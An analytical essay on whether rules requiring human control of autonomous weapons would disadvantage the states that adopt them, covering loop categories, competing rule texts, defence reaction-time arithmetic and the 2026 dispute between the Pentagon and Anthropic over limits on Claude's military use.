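# Would requiring human control of autonomous weapons handicap the states that accept it?

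## The argument and its terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few kinds for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down missiles, and newer software lets engineers give the same ability to cheap drones. Many governments want a human-control rule, meaning any legal or policy requirement that people keep a stated kind of control over such weapons. Critics reply that the rule would slow and weaken the forces that obey it and so help states with fewer scruples. A common answer is that the rule must bind everyone. Diplomats have discussed the issue at the United Nations for more than a decade, and their latest talks, in November 2026, ended without a binding agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*.

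### The weapons and the loop

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, its radar and computer pick out fast objects on a threatening course, and the gun fires without anyone pulling a trigger for each burst.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target, and dives into it. Before launch, its crew programs it to fly to a chosen area and search for enemy radar signals. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates this ability to the early 1990s. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, writes that more than ten countries operate the Harpy.

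Both weapons fit the definition, but their crews leave different decisions to them. The ship's crew knows what the gun is protecting and roughly what it will shoot at, and the engagement lasts seconds. The Harpy's crew launches it without knowing which radar it will hit, when it will strike, or who will be near the target. The Harpy is the clearer example of delegation, which means letting a weapon select and attack targets without a person approving the attack.

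Hammes argues that we should be calm about new autonomous weapons because such weapons have been in service for a long time. This is only partly convincing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, points out in a 2026 paper that older systems run on fixed if-then instructions, so engineers can trace why one fired. Newer targeting software learns from data, and its designers cannot reliably predict what it will do in conditions unlike those in its training data.

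People in the field describe control by placing a human somewhere around a loop of decisions:

- With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each attack before it happens.
- With a **human on the loop**, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can see an error and correct it in time.

A Phalanx in automatic mode with an alert crew counts as on the loop, at least if the crew has time to react. A Harpy is out of the loop after launch. Just Security treats the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" as roughly in the loop and "operator-supervised" as close to on the loop. But *Navigating the Minefield*, by the US Army colonel Ryan Bell (2025), uses "semi-autonomous" for a weapon that attacks within preset limits under an operator's supervision, which is closer to the Pentagon's "operator-supervised".

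The hardware also doesn't determine which category a weapon belongs to. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. An order could move the same drone from one category to another. Terminal guidance, on-board software that steers a weapon through the last stretch to a target already chosen, can also cause confusion. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 used it to keep chasing a target after the radio link had failed. Such a drone flies its final seconds alone, but a person chose its target, so this is not delegation in the sense used here.

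International humanitarian law, which limits how states and armed groups may fight, already applies to all of these weapons. Attackers must tell fighters from civilians and aim only at military targets (distinction). They must not attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). Bell adds that a commander must judge the weapon necessary for a legitimate objective when less harmful means are not reasonably available. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking a target and calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. These duties fall on people and hold even when the enemy ignores them, but none of them mentions a human in the loop. A commander who launches a Harpy must judge beforehand which civilians might be near a radar that nobody has yet located, and lawyers disagree about how far in advance such a judgment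 can be made. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, working with the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore asked what type and degree of human control the law, ethics and military operations require in practice.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the case that a human-control rule handicaps those who accept it, together with the usual remedy, runs as follows.

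1. Human control reduces operational efficiency, the military results that a force achieves for a given amount of time, personnel, weapons and error.
2. The loss is large enough to matter between opponents.
3. Some states would not accept the rule, or would accept it and break it.
4. So the states that obey are at a disadvantage.
5. So the principles must be negotiated and must bind everyone.

The argument has a small gap before step 4 and a large one after it. The small gap is that a state may refuse a rule and still behave much as the rule would require. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that the two countries looked set to oppose the opening of talks on binding rules in November 2026. Yet on Just Security's reading of Pentagon policy in July of that year, the American military did not authorize any fully autonomous offensive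 weapons. A state's refusal to sign puts others at a disadvantage only if that state then hands control to its weapons and gains by doing so.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that competition for speed will eventually push people out of the loop, but that he expects this to take decades. If he is right, step 2 could be false of today's forces but true of later ones.

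The main gap in the argument is between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 describes a handicap. A government that believes in the handicap could choose to have no rule, adopt the rule anyway and accept the handicap, or hold out for a rule that also binds its rivals. Steps 1 to 4 give no reason to favor the third option. Each choice needs a further premise, and people who agree about the handicap disagree about that premise.

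Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, comes close to the first choice in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He wants autonomous weapons to comply with existing humanitarian law and would welcome shared guidelines, but he opposes bans and "excessive restrictions". He argues that it is self-defeating for a country to enforce arms control on itself while its adversaries build what they like. He also assumes that treaties will not restrain those adversaries but a strong deterrent will. Hammes goes further and makes delegation a duty, since he can hardly imagine a less ethical decision than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win. That duty depends on step 2, because it loses most of its force if delegation does not decide who wins.

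The further premise for the second choice can be moral. Human Rights Watch objects that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and that targeting software reduces people to data points. If killing people this way is wrong, it is wrong whatever Russia or China does. A rival's conduct can increase the disadvantage of following the rule, but it doesn't change the reason for the rule. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), campaigners therefore called for taking the issue elsewhere after the UN talks failed. A treaty made outside a consensus forum would not need the consent of every military power.

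Bell reaches the second choice on more military grounds. Writing in December 2025 as a US Army War College fellow, he acknowledges the worry about disadvantage but holds that it does not outweigh the need for rules. He does not estimate the disadvantage, so his paper is not evidence that it is small. He does argue that states that race to remove human control will end up with brittle weapons that an enemy can easily fool, which gives some reason to think that keeping control could be an advantage. He also makes the rule less of a burden by letting weapons attack on their own when jamming cuts the radio link, within strict limits of place and time that a commander has approved in advance.

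Diplomats talk most about the third choice. The academic Mark Tsagas, in The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), writes that it is held back by governments' fear that even agreeing on a definition could restrict their forces on the battlefield. The Dutch defence minister has called the governments' position a prisoner's dilemma. Tsagas, who favours regulation, notes that fewer than half of the countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI signed its commitment, although it was not binding. That fits his account but does not prove it, since a government can decline to sign because it fears its rivals, wants the weapons or dislikes international commitments in general.

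The difference matters because step 3 can rule out step 5. If some states would refuse the rule whatever others did, or would sign it and cheat, negotiation cannot produce the rule for all that step 5 calls for. Step 5 makes sense only if states that reject the rule today would keep it if their rivals did too, which is called reciprocity. Reciprocity also requires a way for each side to find out whether the other is complying. Someone who argues that Russia and China will ignore any rule, and that the answer is a rule for all, has to give up one of the two claims. Deptula is consistent on this point, because he doubts that treaties will work and does not ask for one.

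### What efficiency measures

Step 1 sounds like a single claim, but operational efficiency covers at least four things that an army could count separately.

The first is time per attack. Officers speak of a kill chain of six tasks: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Deptula argues that the side that completes the chain faster has a significant advantage. But a human-control rule need not slow all six tasks. A person who approves a target adds delay at one point, and software can still search and track at its own speed.

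Success per weapon is the share of launched weapons that hit their intended targets. Human control lowers this share mainly by making weapons depend on a radio link. If a drone must wait for approval and jamming cuts the link, it may never attack.

Requiring human control could also limit how many weapons each operator can use. Hammes reports that Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for delivery in 2023 and had trained 10,000 pilots, and he argues that autonomy is the only practical way to have thousands of drones in the air at once. The limit depends largely on what the operator has to do. Steering a drone takes one person's full attention, but approving targets for drones that steer themselves takes much less, and a rule might require only approval.

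The last measure is wrongful or wasted attacks, which hit civilians, friendly troops, decoys or wrecks. A human-control rule might improve efficiency on this measure. Deptula expects the opposite, because software does not get tired, frightened or hungry, but he gives no error rates to support this. ARI argues that a person in the loop protects military effectiveness, since people can notice failures that the software cannot flag. But ARI wants Congress to require a five-second pause for a human decision, and it would exempt fast defensive systems from that pause, which amounts to conceding step 1 for weapons like the ship's gun.

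Requiring human approval can reduce a unit's total hits but increase its useful ones. In an invented example, a unit launches 100 drones that need no approval. Sixty hit something, but 15 of those hits are on decoys, wrecks or civilian cars, which leaves 45 useful hits. With human approval, delays and lost links cut the total to 50, but the operators reject most of the bad targets, so only 3 hits are bad and 47 are useful. If the enemy jams the radio heavily, only 30 of the drones awaiting approval hit anything, 2 of them wrongly. That leaves 28 useful hits, 17 fewer than without approval.

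So step 1 may be true in one battle and false in another, and speed alone can't settle which. Hitting a decoy wastes a drone, but hitting a civilian car kills people, so a commander who counts both simply as "error" in the sum gives the second far too little weight.

### What a lower ethical threshold means

The states in step 3 are assumed to have a lower ethical threshold, meaning that they are willing to accept something worse for military gain. That could be any of three things. A government may accept more wrongful harm, such as more dead civilians for the same target. It may accept less reliable weapons, and field a drone before anyone has tested its software properly. Or it may accept less accountability, so that no record shows who approved an attack and no officer answers for it.

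A state can tolerate civilian deaths, unreliable weapons or a lack of accountability without tolerating all three. A navy might send poorly tested drones over open sea, where there are few civilians to hit, and an army might keep meticulous records of attacks that kill a great many. The military benefits also differ. A force that tolerates civilian deaths can attack sooner and on weaker evidence. A force that tolerates unreliable weapons can get them to the front earlier, though they may strike its own troops. Dropping accountability reduces paperwork and legal review, but it is harder to see how that would help win a battle.

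Deptula writes that neither Russia nor China is inclined to follow humanitarian law. For Russia he cites its conduct in Ukraine, and for China a UN report on human rights abuses in Xinjiang, which concerns how China treats people at home and is weak evidence of how its forces would fight. His other example is the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. By his own description, the attackers in Ukraine and Israel targeted civilians on purpose. Such acts show a willingness to do harm, but a force can act on that willingness with humans controlling every weapon, so they do not show that it would gain by delegating decisions to autonomous weapons.

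Officials seldom use the exact phrase "lower ethical threshold", but governments apply the idea to their rivals and rarely to themselves. Deptula, for instance, contrasts the US military's published ethical principles for AI with Russia's conduct. Yet the second meaning, accepting less reliable weapons, may also fit the United States. The US Secretary of War has called for the adoption of AI at "wartime speed", and ARI interprets American policy under two administrations as a judgment that moving slowly is worse than moving before resolving questions of safety, reliability and oversight. If that interpretation is correct, the United States has lowered its own threshold in this sense, and a Russian or Chinese general could put the United States in step 3 of the argument.

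## What a human-control rule would require

Step 1 of the argument, that human control reduces operational efficiency, can be checked only against the text of a specific rule. The strictest text in common discussion would require a sailor to approve each attack by a ship's gun, and an incoming missile might well hit the ship before the sailor could respond. Under the loosest, the United States can field almost any autonomous weapon with approval from enough senior officials. Both rules are called human control, so people who argue about its effect on efficiency without specifying a text may be arguing about different rules.

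### Five kinds of rule

An approval rule requires a person to authorize every attack. Armed forces have sometimes worked under similar rules. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search an area that its crew had marked out and choose its own target there. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let a person choose the target with a laser. At least part of the cost of approval in this case was the money spent on engineering, and the modification gave the air force a missile that its crews could use in Afghanistan.

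The effect of an approval rule depends heavily on what counts as one attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy usually known as Directive 3000.09, lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count. If an approval rule borrowed that definition, an operator could send a dozen missiles against a column of twelve tanks with one decision, and the missiles could divide the tanks among themselves. If the rule required a decision for each tank, the operator would have to make twelve, and the column might scatter in the meantime.

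A supervision rule puts the human on the loop. The directive defines supervised weapons as those whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a weapon whose stop button nobody could press in time would not qualify.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a version of this rule into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon would have to design and use its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Each system would have to:

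- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that restore manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The committee's bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and it would forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of these requirements would take money and design work but add no delay in combat. Supervision could add some delay, but the bill doesn't make clear whether someone must supervise the weapon or only be able to. A commander could switch the weapon on and walk away if the ability is enough, while a Harpy with no radio link would break the law if someone has to watch. The committee did not intend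 the bill to slow the use of these technologies, since it urges the Pentagon in the same draft to "maximize uses" of them.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by SIPRI and the Red Cross (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), recommends a mix of controls to make up for what the user cannot know at launch. Users can limit the weapon's types of target, area of operation, running time and effects. They can control its surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise it and step in.

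A preset-limits rule requires only the controls that a commander can set before launch. It needs no radio link and adds no delay once the weapon is in the air. The force will miss some targets, however, because the weapon cannot attack an enemy who is just outside the permitted area or who appears after the time limit. The Dutch government has defended a version of this approach, in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack. This is plausible for a strike on a fixed radar site that planners have studied, but much less so for a weapon that searches for its own targets, since the enemy can park a mobile radar next to a school after the launch.

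Newer Harpys can circle for up to nine hours. A rule that only required preset limits would allow nine hours over a suburb as well as ten minutes over open sea, so it would mean little without numbers or a test. Boulanin and colleagues offer a legal test under which the user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in an attack and be able to limit those effects as humanitarian law requires.

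Other proposals ban some weapons outright. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects are unpredictable by design. The rules would allow other autonomous weapons under tight constraints, including human supervision and the ability to intervene. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of November 18, the ICRC again pressed states to act now if they want to preserve meaningful human control.

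A ban on targeting people would not handicap a navy shooting at missiles, but it would seriously handicap an army that wants drones to hunt infantry on their own. Lawyers would also have to decide how it applies to crewed vehicles, because a tank is an object with people inside. The effect of the ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to estimate because it depends on how strictly states read it. A strict reading would cover many new weapons, given ARI's warning about software that learns from data, while a loose one would cover only weapons that sensible commanders would not want anyway.

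Directive 3000.09 is the loosest of the five. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that talk of a loop wrongly implies constant oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that the judgment that counts is made before launch by the person who authorizes force. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged the value of the language on human judgment, but complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

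The directive pairs its vague standard with a demanding review. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve them again before the forces receive them. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends and, if it can't, will stop or request an operator's input. The directive therefore contains a preset-limits rule, though the commander sets the limits. Supervised defensive systems that attack only objects can skip this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Engineers and officials do nearly all of the work of complying, often years before a battle.

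### What each rule would permit

The five rules give very different results when applied to six systems. The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system that can fire automatically. The swarm is a group of drones that finds targets and divides them up without human approval.

| System | Approval of each attack | Supervision with power to stop | Preset limits on target, area and time | Ban on targeting people and on unpredictable weapons | "Appropriate" judgment (Directive 3000.09) |
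|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship gun, automatic mode | No | Yes, if the crew has time to react | Yes | Yes | Yes, without senior review |
| Patriot, automatic mode | No | Yes, if the crew has time to react | Yes | Yes against missiles, unclear against crewed aircraft | Yes, without senior review for supervised defence against missiles |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | No | No, unless a link lets the crew call it off | Only with a small area and a short flight | Probably, since it aims at radars | Yes, if senior review approves it |
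| Drone with terminal guidance | Yes | Yes, but doubtful once the link fails | Yes | Yes | Yes, without senior review |
| Drone swarm choosing its own targets | No | Only if an operator can follow it and stop it in time | Only within tight limits | Not against people, and otherwise only if predictable | Yes, if senior review approves it |
| Software that only recommends targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without senior review |

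A lawyer could dispute several of these entries, especially the ones that begin with "only", because states have not agreed how small an area or how short a flight would be enough. The broad pattern is fairly robust, though. Critics often cite the missile that is seconds from impact, which is a strong objection to an approval rule, a weaker one to a supervision rule, and hardly an objection to the other three. A state could accept both of the Red Cross bans and still keep its ship guns in automatic mode. A rule would restrict the swarm most, since every text except the American directive either forbids or confines it.

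The drone with terminal guidance is also an exception to the order from strict to loose. It satisfies an approval rule because a person chose its target. But nobody can call it off once jamming has cut the link, so a badly worded supervision rule could forbid a weapon that an approval rule allows.

All five rules permit software that only recommends targets, however bad its recommendations are, because a person still makes the decision. If that person accepts every recommendation without checking it, the rule changes little except who is recorded as having made the decision.

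### A strict default with agreed exceptions

The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think no single level of control suits every weapon. In their scheme, a person must choose the target by default. Software may suggest several targets, but the person must do more than approve the software's choice, so this default is stricter than an ordinary approval rule. States could then agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

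Each exception would be an if-then rule that sets what control people must keep, based on the weapon's task, where a force uses it, and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells and works in a setting with few surprises, then a person need only supervise it and be able to override it. That exception would cover the ship's gun.

For targets that planners chose in advance, a person would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. Approval would also be enough on the high seas or in a desert without civilians, where someone still has to notice whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm would need stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept full delegation only if the limits on time and space were so tight that the operator was really choosing the target.

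This would avoid most of the harm to missile defence while keeping a strict rule for weapons that roam. But a government that worries about its rivals would have a problem with weapons nobody has thought of yet, because they would fall under the strict default until other states agreed to an exception. A rival without such a weapon would have little reason to agree. Under the American directive, the Pentagon's own officials would review such a weapon instead. Both systems require someone to describe the permitted cases before a war starts, and in 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers fought publicly over whether that is possible.

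### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and no direct view of how the military used the model. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

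A supplier's contract is much more limited than a treaty, since it covers one product and the customer can buy another. Still, this contract had the same structure as the Amoroso and Tamburrini scheme, a prohibition with room for exceptions, and the two sides spent months discussing what the exceptions might be.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. He gave his side in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026) and on a podcast, which SecurityWeek covered in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one scenario he put to the company, a Chinese hypersonic missile is approaching and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. A human operator may not be able to see the target, and Michael considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space. In another, hundreds of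 drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and only an automatic laser can shoot them down in time. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each scenario.

Michael decided the method was hopeless. He said on the podcast that he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military will use AI for, and he told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception "for a three-million-person department". He also said that Anthropic wanted a phone call whenever a new case came up. In a sworn declaration, he said Anthropic made that demand at a meeting on December 4, 2025.

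Anthropic called this description "patently false", and Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. The California district court treated Michael's version of the remark as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any other restriction on the military's chain of decisions.

Michael's objection is a good one against a list of scenarios, which will always be too short, but an exception can describe a class of cases instead. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already does this. It exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they attack objects to defend a base or a crewed platform against a sudden or overwhelming attack. The laser at the base qualifies if someone is watching it and can switch it off.

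The case of the hypersonic missile is less clear. The Department of Defense counts networked defences as installation defence even when they stand far from the installation they protect. But Michael was thinking of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would partly sit in space, and shielding a whole country goes beyond defending an installation.

It is also doubtful that both cases needed an exception. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position on February 26, he described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely. A laser with an alert crew does not do that, and shooting down drones with nobody aboard is not obviously "lethal". A better definition might have made it unnecessary to ask for an exception.

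Michael's argument is stronger for a case that fits none of the classes. Even the Pentagon did not fully trust its own categories, since it included a waiver for urgent need. The waiver keeps the decision inside the department. If Michael's account of the phone call is accurate, Anthropic's version would have given that decision to a supplier's executive, possibly in the middle of an attack. A treaty that required agreement on each new exception would give it to other governments, which would take longer still.

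Anthropic's argument was mainly about what its product could do. Amodei wrote in emails to Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. In his February statement, he described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

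He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability, and wrote that, as far as the company knew, its two limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Anthropic also defended the limits as a matter of values, saying that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Unlike Human Rights Watch's moral objection, an argument based on unreliability would weaken if the model improved. A limit justified this way therefore needs a test for when it ends, such as an error rate that an independent laboratory could measure under battlefield conditions. Without such a test, the company decides when its own product is ready, and the customer has to trust its judgment.

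That was close to what the Pentagon said it could not accept. At a meeting on February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to do the same. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

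Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the same point in milder terms. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Amodei had conceded the principle, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier makes a military decision when it attaches conditions to a sale.

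On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." If he meant it, the two sides had almost found wording that both could accept. This is weak evidence that such wording was possible, because one can't tell from the remark alone how the draft dealt with autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and lacked a sound basis for the designation under the first law. The judge noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

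On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary on a small AI news site, quotes the main passages. The majority held that the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also accepted Hegseth's choice of a clean break over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by the Pentagon's main contractors. This reasoning is much like Michael's objection, although the judges were discussing how to remove a product, not how to write a rule for weapons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

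On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

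Claude's reliability came up when the appeals judges heard the case in May, though neither court had to decide whether it was reliable enough to run a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao, who called it "a fundamental black box". Both judges suggested that this gave the Pentagon grounds to see the company as a risk. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

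## When a human decision takes too long

Emil Michael's two scenarios, the hypersonic missile and the drones over a sleeping base, both rest on the claim that a person would decide too slowly. Simple arithmetic can test that claim, and the answer depends on the speed of the attack, the range of the sensors and the number of targets.

### The time budget

A defender has from the time a sensor detects the attacker until the attacker reaches the minimum intercept range, the distance inside which shooting it down no longer helps.

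time available = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed

The crew must then subtract the time it needs for tracking, identification and firing. A person can spend whatever is left on deciding.

In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 2 km. The missile covers those 23 km in about 77 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 27 seconds at 850 metres per second. If tracking and identification take 8 seconds, and firing and the interceptor's flight take another 7, the crew has about 62 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile and about 12 seconds for the faster one.

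Twelve seconds is probably too short for a human decision. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), an account of the US Navy's self-defence systems, puts a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. In its example, a supersonic sea-skimming missile appears over the horizon about 18 km away, 20 seconds before it hits. The paper rules out human approval in that case.

Fifteen seconds is not a fixed limit, though. The destroyer USS Carney spent months shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthis launched from Yemen. Its commander, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that an engagement with a ballistic missile lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck. Robertson didn't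 say whether a person approved each shot, so this is only weak evidence that human approval can work at such speeds.

Better sensors also give people more time to decide. Another 5 km of detection range adds about 6 seconds against the fast missile, which would increase the time available from 12 seconds to 18 and make approval possible again. A ship's own radar cannot detect a missile beyond its horizon, but the ship can use radar data from other ships. The cost of an approval rule therefore includes more radars and better links between them.

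Even when a crew decides in time, the delay may leave it with fewer shots. Prengaman and colleagues give the formulas. If each attempt stops a missile with probability p, then M attempts stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. The chance of stopping all of N missiles is that probability raised to the power N. If p = 0.8 and the raid has four missiles, a ship with three attempts at each missile stops the whole raid 97% of the time. If waiting for approval leaves time for only two attempts per missile, the figure drops to 85%, so the risk of at least one hit rises from 3% to 15%. This loss of attempts is a better argument against approval rules in missile defence than the usual one about seconds to impact, since it can hold even for slow missiles.

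### Fifty drones at once

With many targets, the decisions queue. If a person must approve each one, the defence needs

number of targets × seconds per decision ÷ number of operators

and this has to be less than the time available. Fifty drones fly towards a base at 40 metres per second, and the defenders first see them 3 km out. Even if the crew could shoot them at the fence, it has 75 seconds. Two operators who take five seconds per target need 125. When the drones arrive, the operators have approved 30 of the 50, and that allows no time for shooting.

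The numbers are again illustrative, but the 3 km is realistic. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) gives a detection range of 3.5 km for the counter-drone system Drone Dome against a small target. It also gives a calculated warning time of 60 seconds at a range of 3 km against a Switchblade 600 in its final dive.

A radar that detected the drones at 6 km would double the time to 150 seconds, and the two operators would finish with 25 seconds to spare. But the attacker could then send a hundred drones. A larger raid means more targets to approve one by one in the same amount of time, so a defender who relies on individual approval has to keep adding operators or radars.

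Approving fire against the whole raid as one decision takes five seconds and leaves 70. In that time the person can judge whether the group is hostile and whether friendly aircraft are supposed to be in that part of the sky. But nobody can check fifty dots in five seconds, so if a rescue helicopter is flying behind the drones, the software has to avoid targeting it. Approving fire against a whole raid therefore gives a person real control over when and where the weapons fire, but much less over what they hit.

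| Illustrative attack | Time available | Approval of each target | One approval for the raid | Supervision with power to stop | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 77 s | Works, but may cost a shot | Same thing | Works | Work |
| One missile at 850 m/s | 27 s | Fails, or barely works | Same thing | Works if the crew is alert | Work |
| Fifty drones at 40 m/s | 75 s | Fails with two operators | Works | Works for the raid, hardly for a single drone | Work |
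| Rocket at 200 m/s, fired at a tank from 200 m | 1 s | Fails | Fails | Fails | Work |

The rocket is the only attack in the table that is too fast for human supervision as well as human approval. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and fire at it. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) reports that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. The crew can switch the system off but cannot intervene during an engagement. A rule requiring human supervision would forbid these systems unless it made an exception for them, even though they attack only projectiles.

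### Automatic modes

Armed forces faced this problem long before modern AI. Engineers built the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, and SIPRI found such systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) traces the American ship defences to three missile attacks. These sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967 and the British HMS Sheffield in 1982, and nearly sank the USS Stark in 1987. The United States was not at war when the missiles hit the Stark, so a navy cannot count on its crews being ready.

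Most air defences let operators switch between a mode in which they approve each launch and one in which the system fires by itself under supervision. A Phalanx in automatic mode fires only at objects within a set range of speeds, which sailors can adjust. According to Jordan Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, an operator can turn on automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in.

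SIPRI found little public information about when crews use each mode. It assumes that close-in guns normally run under supervision, and that Patriot and Iron Dome crews choose the mode according to the threat. On ships with the American Aegis combat system, which can also attack, the fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

The designers of these systems expected most of the human judgment to come before the attack. Whitely retells a fictional battle from a Navy planning document. Early in the evening, officers enter the conditions under which each ship may fire. When an aircraft launches missiles at the ships, the officers assess the targets, engage them in semi-automatic mode, and let the automatic mode destroy the last ones. One ship is outside the data network and survives only because its system reacts on its own.

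An automatic system will occasionally attack the wrong thing, with what Prengaman and colleagues call "little or no time for intervention". Patriot, for example, has mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft. To limit such errors, the engineers set a tolerable rate of false actions for each step, with a stricter limit for launching a missile than for pointing a radar. Crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to define where the system may fire. Both limits are set in advance, so they take no time during the attack.

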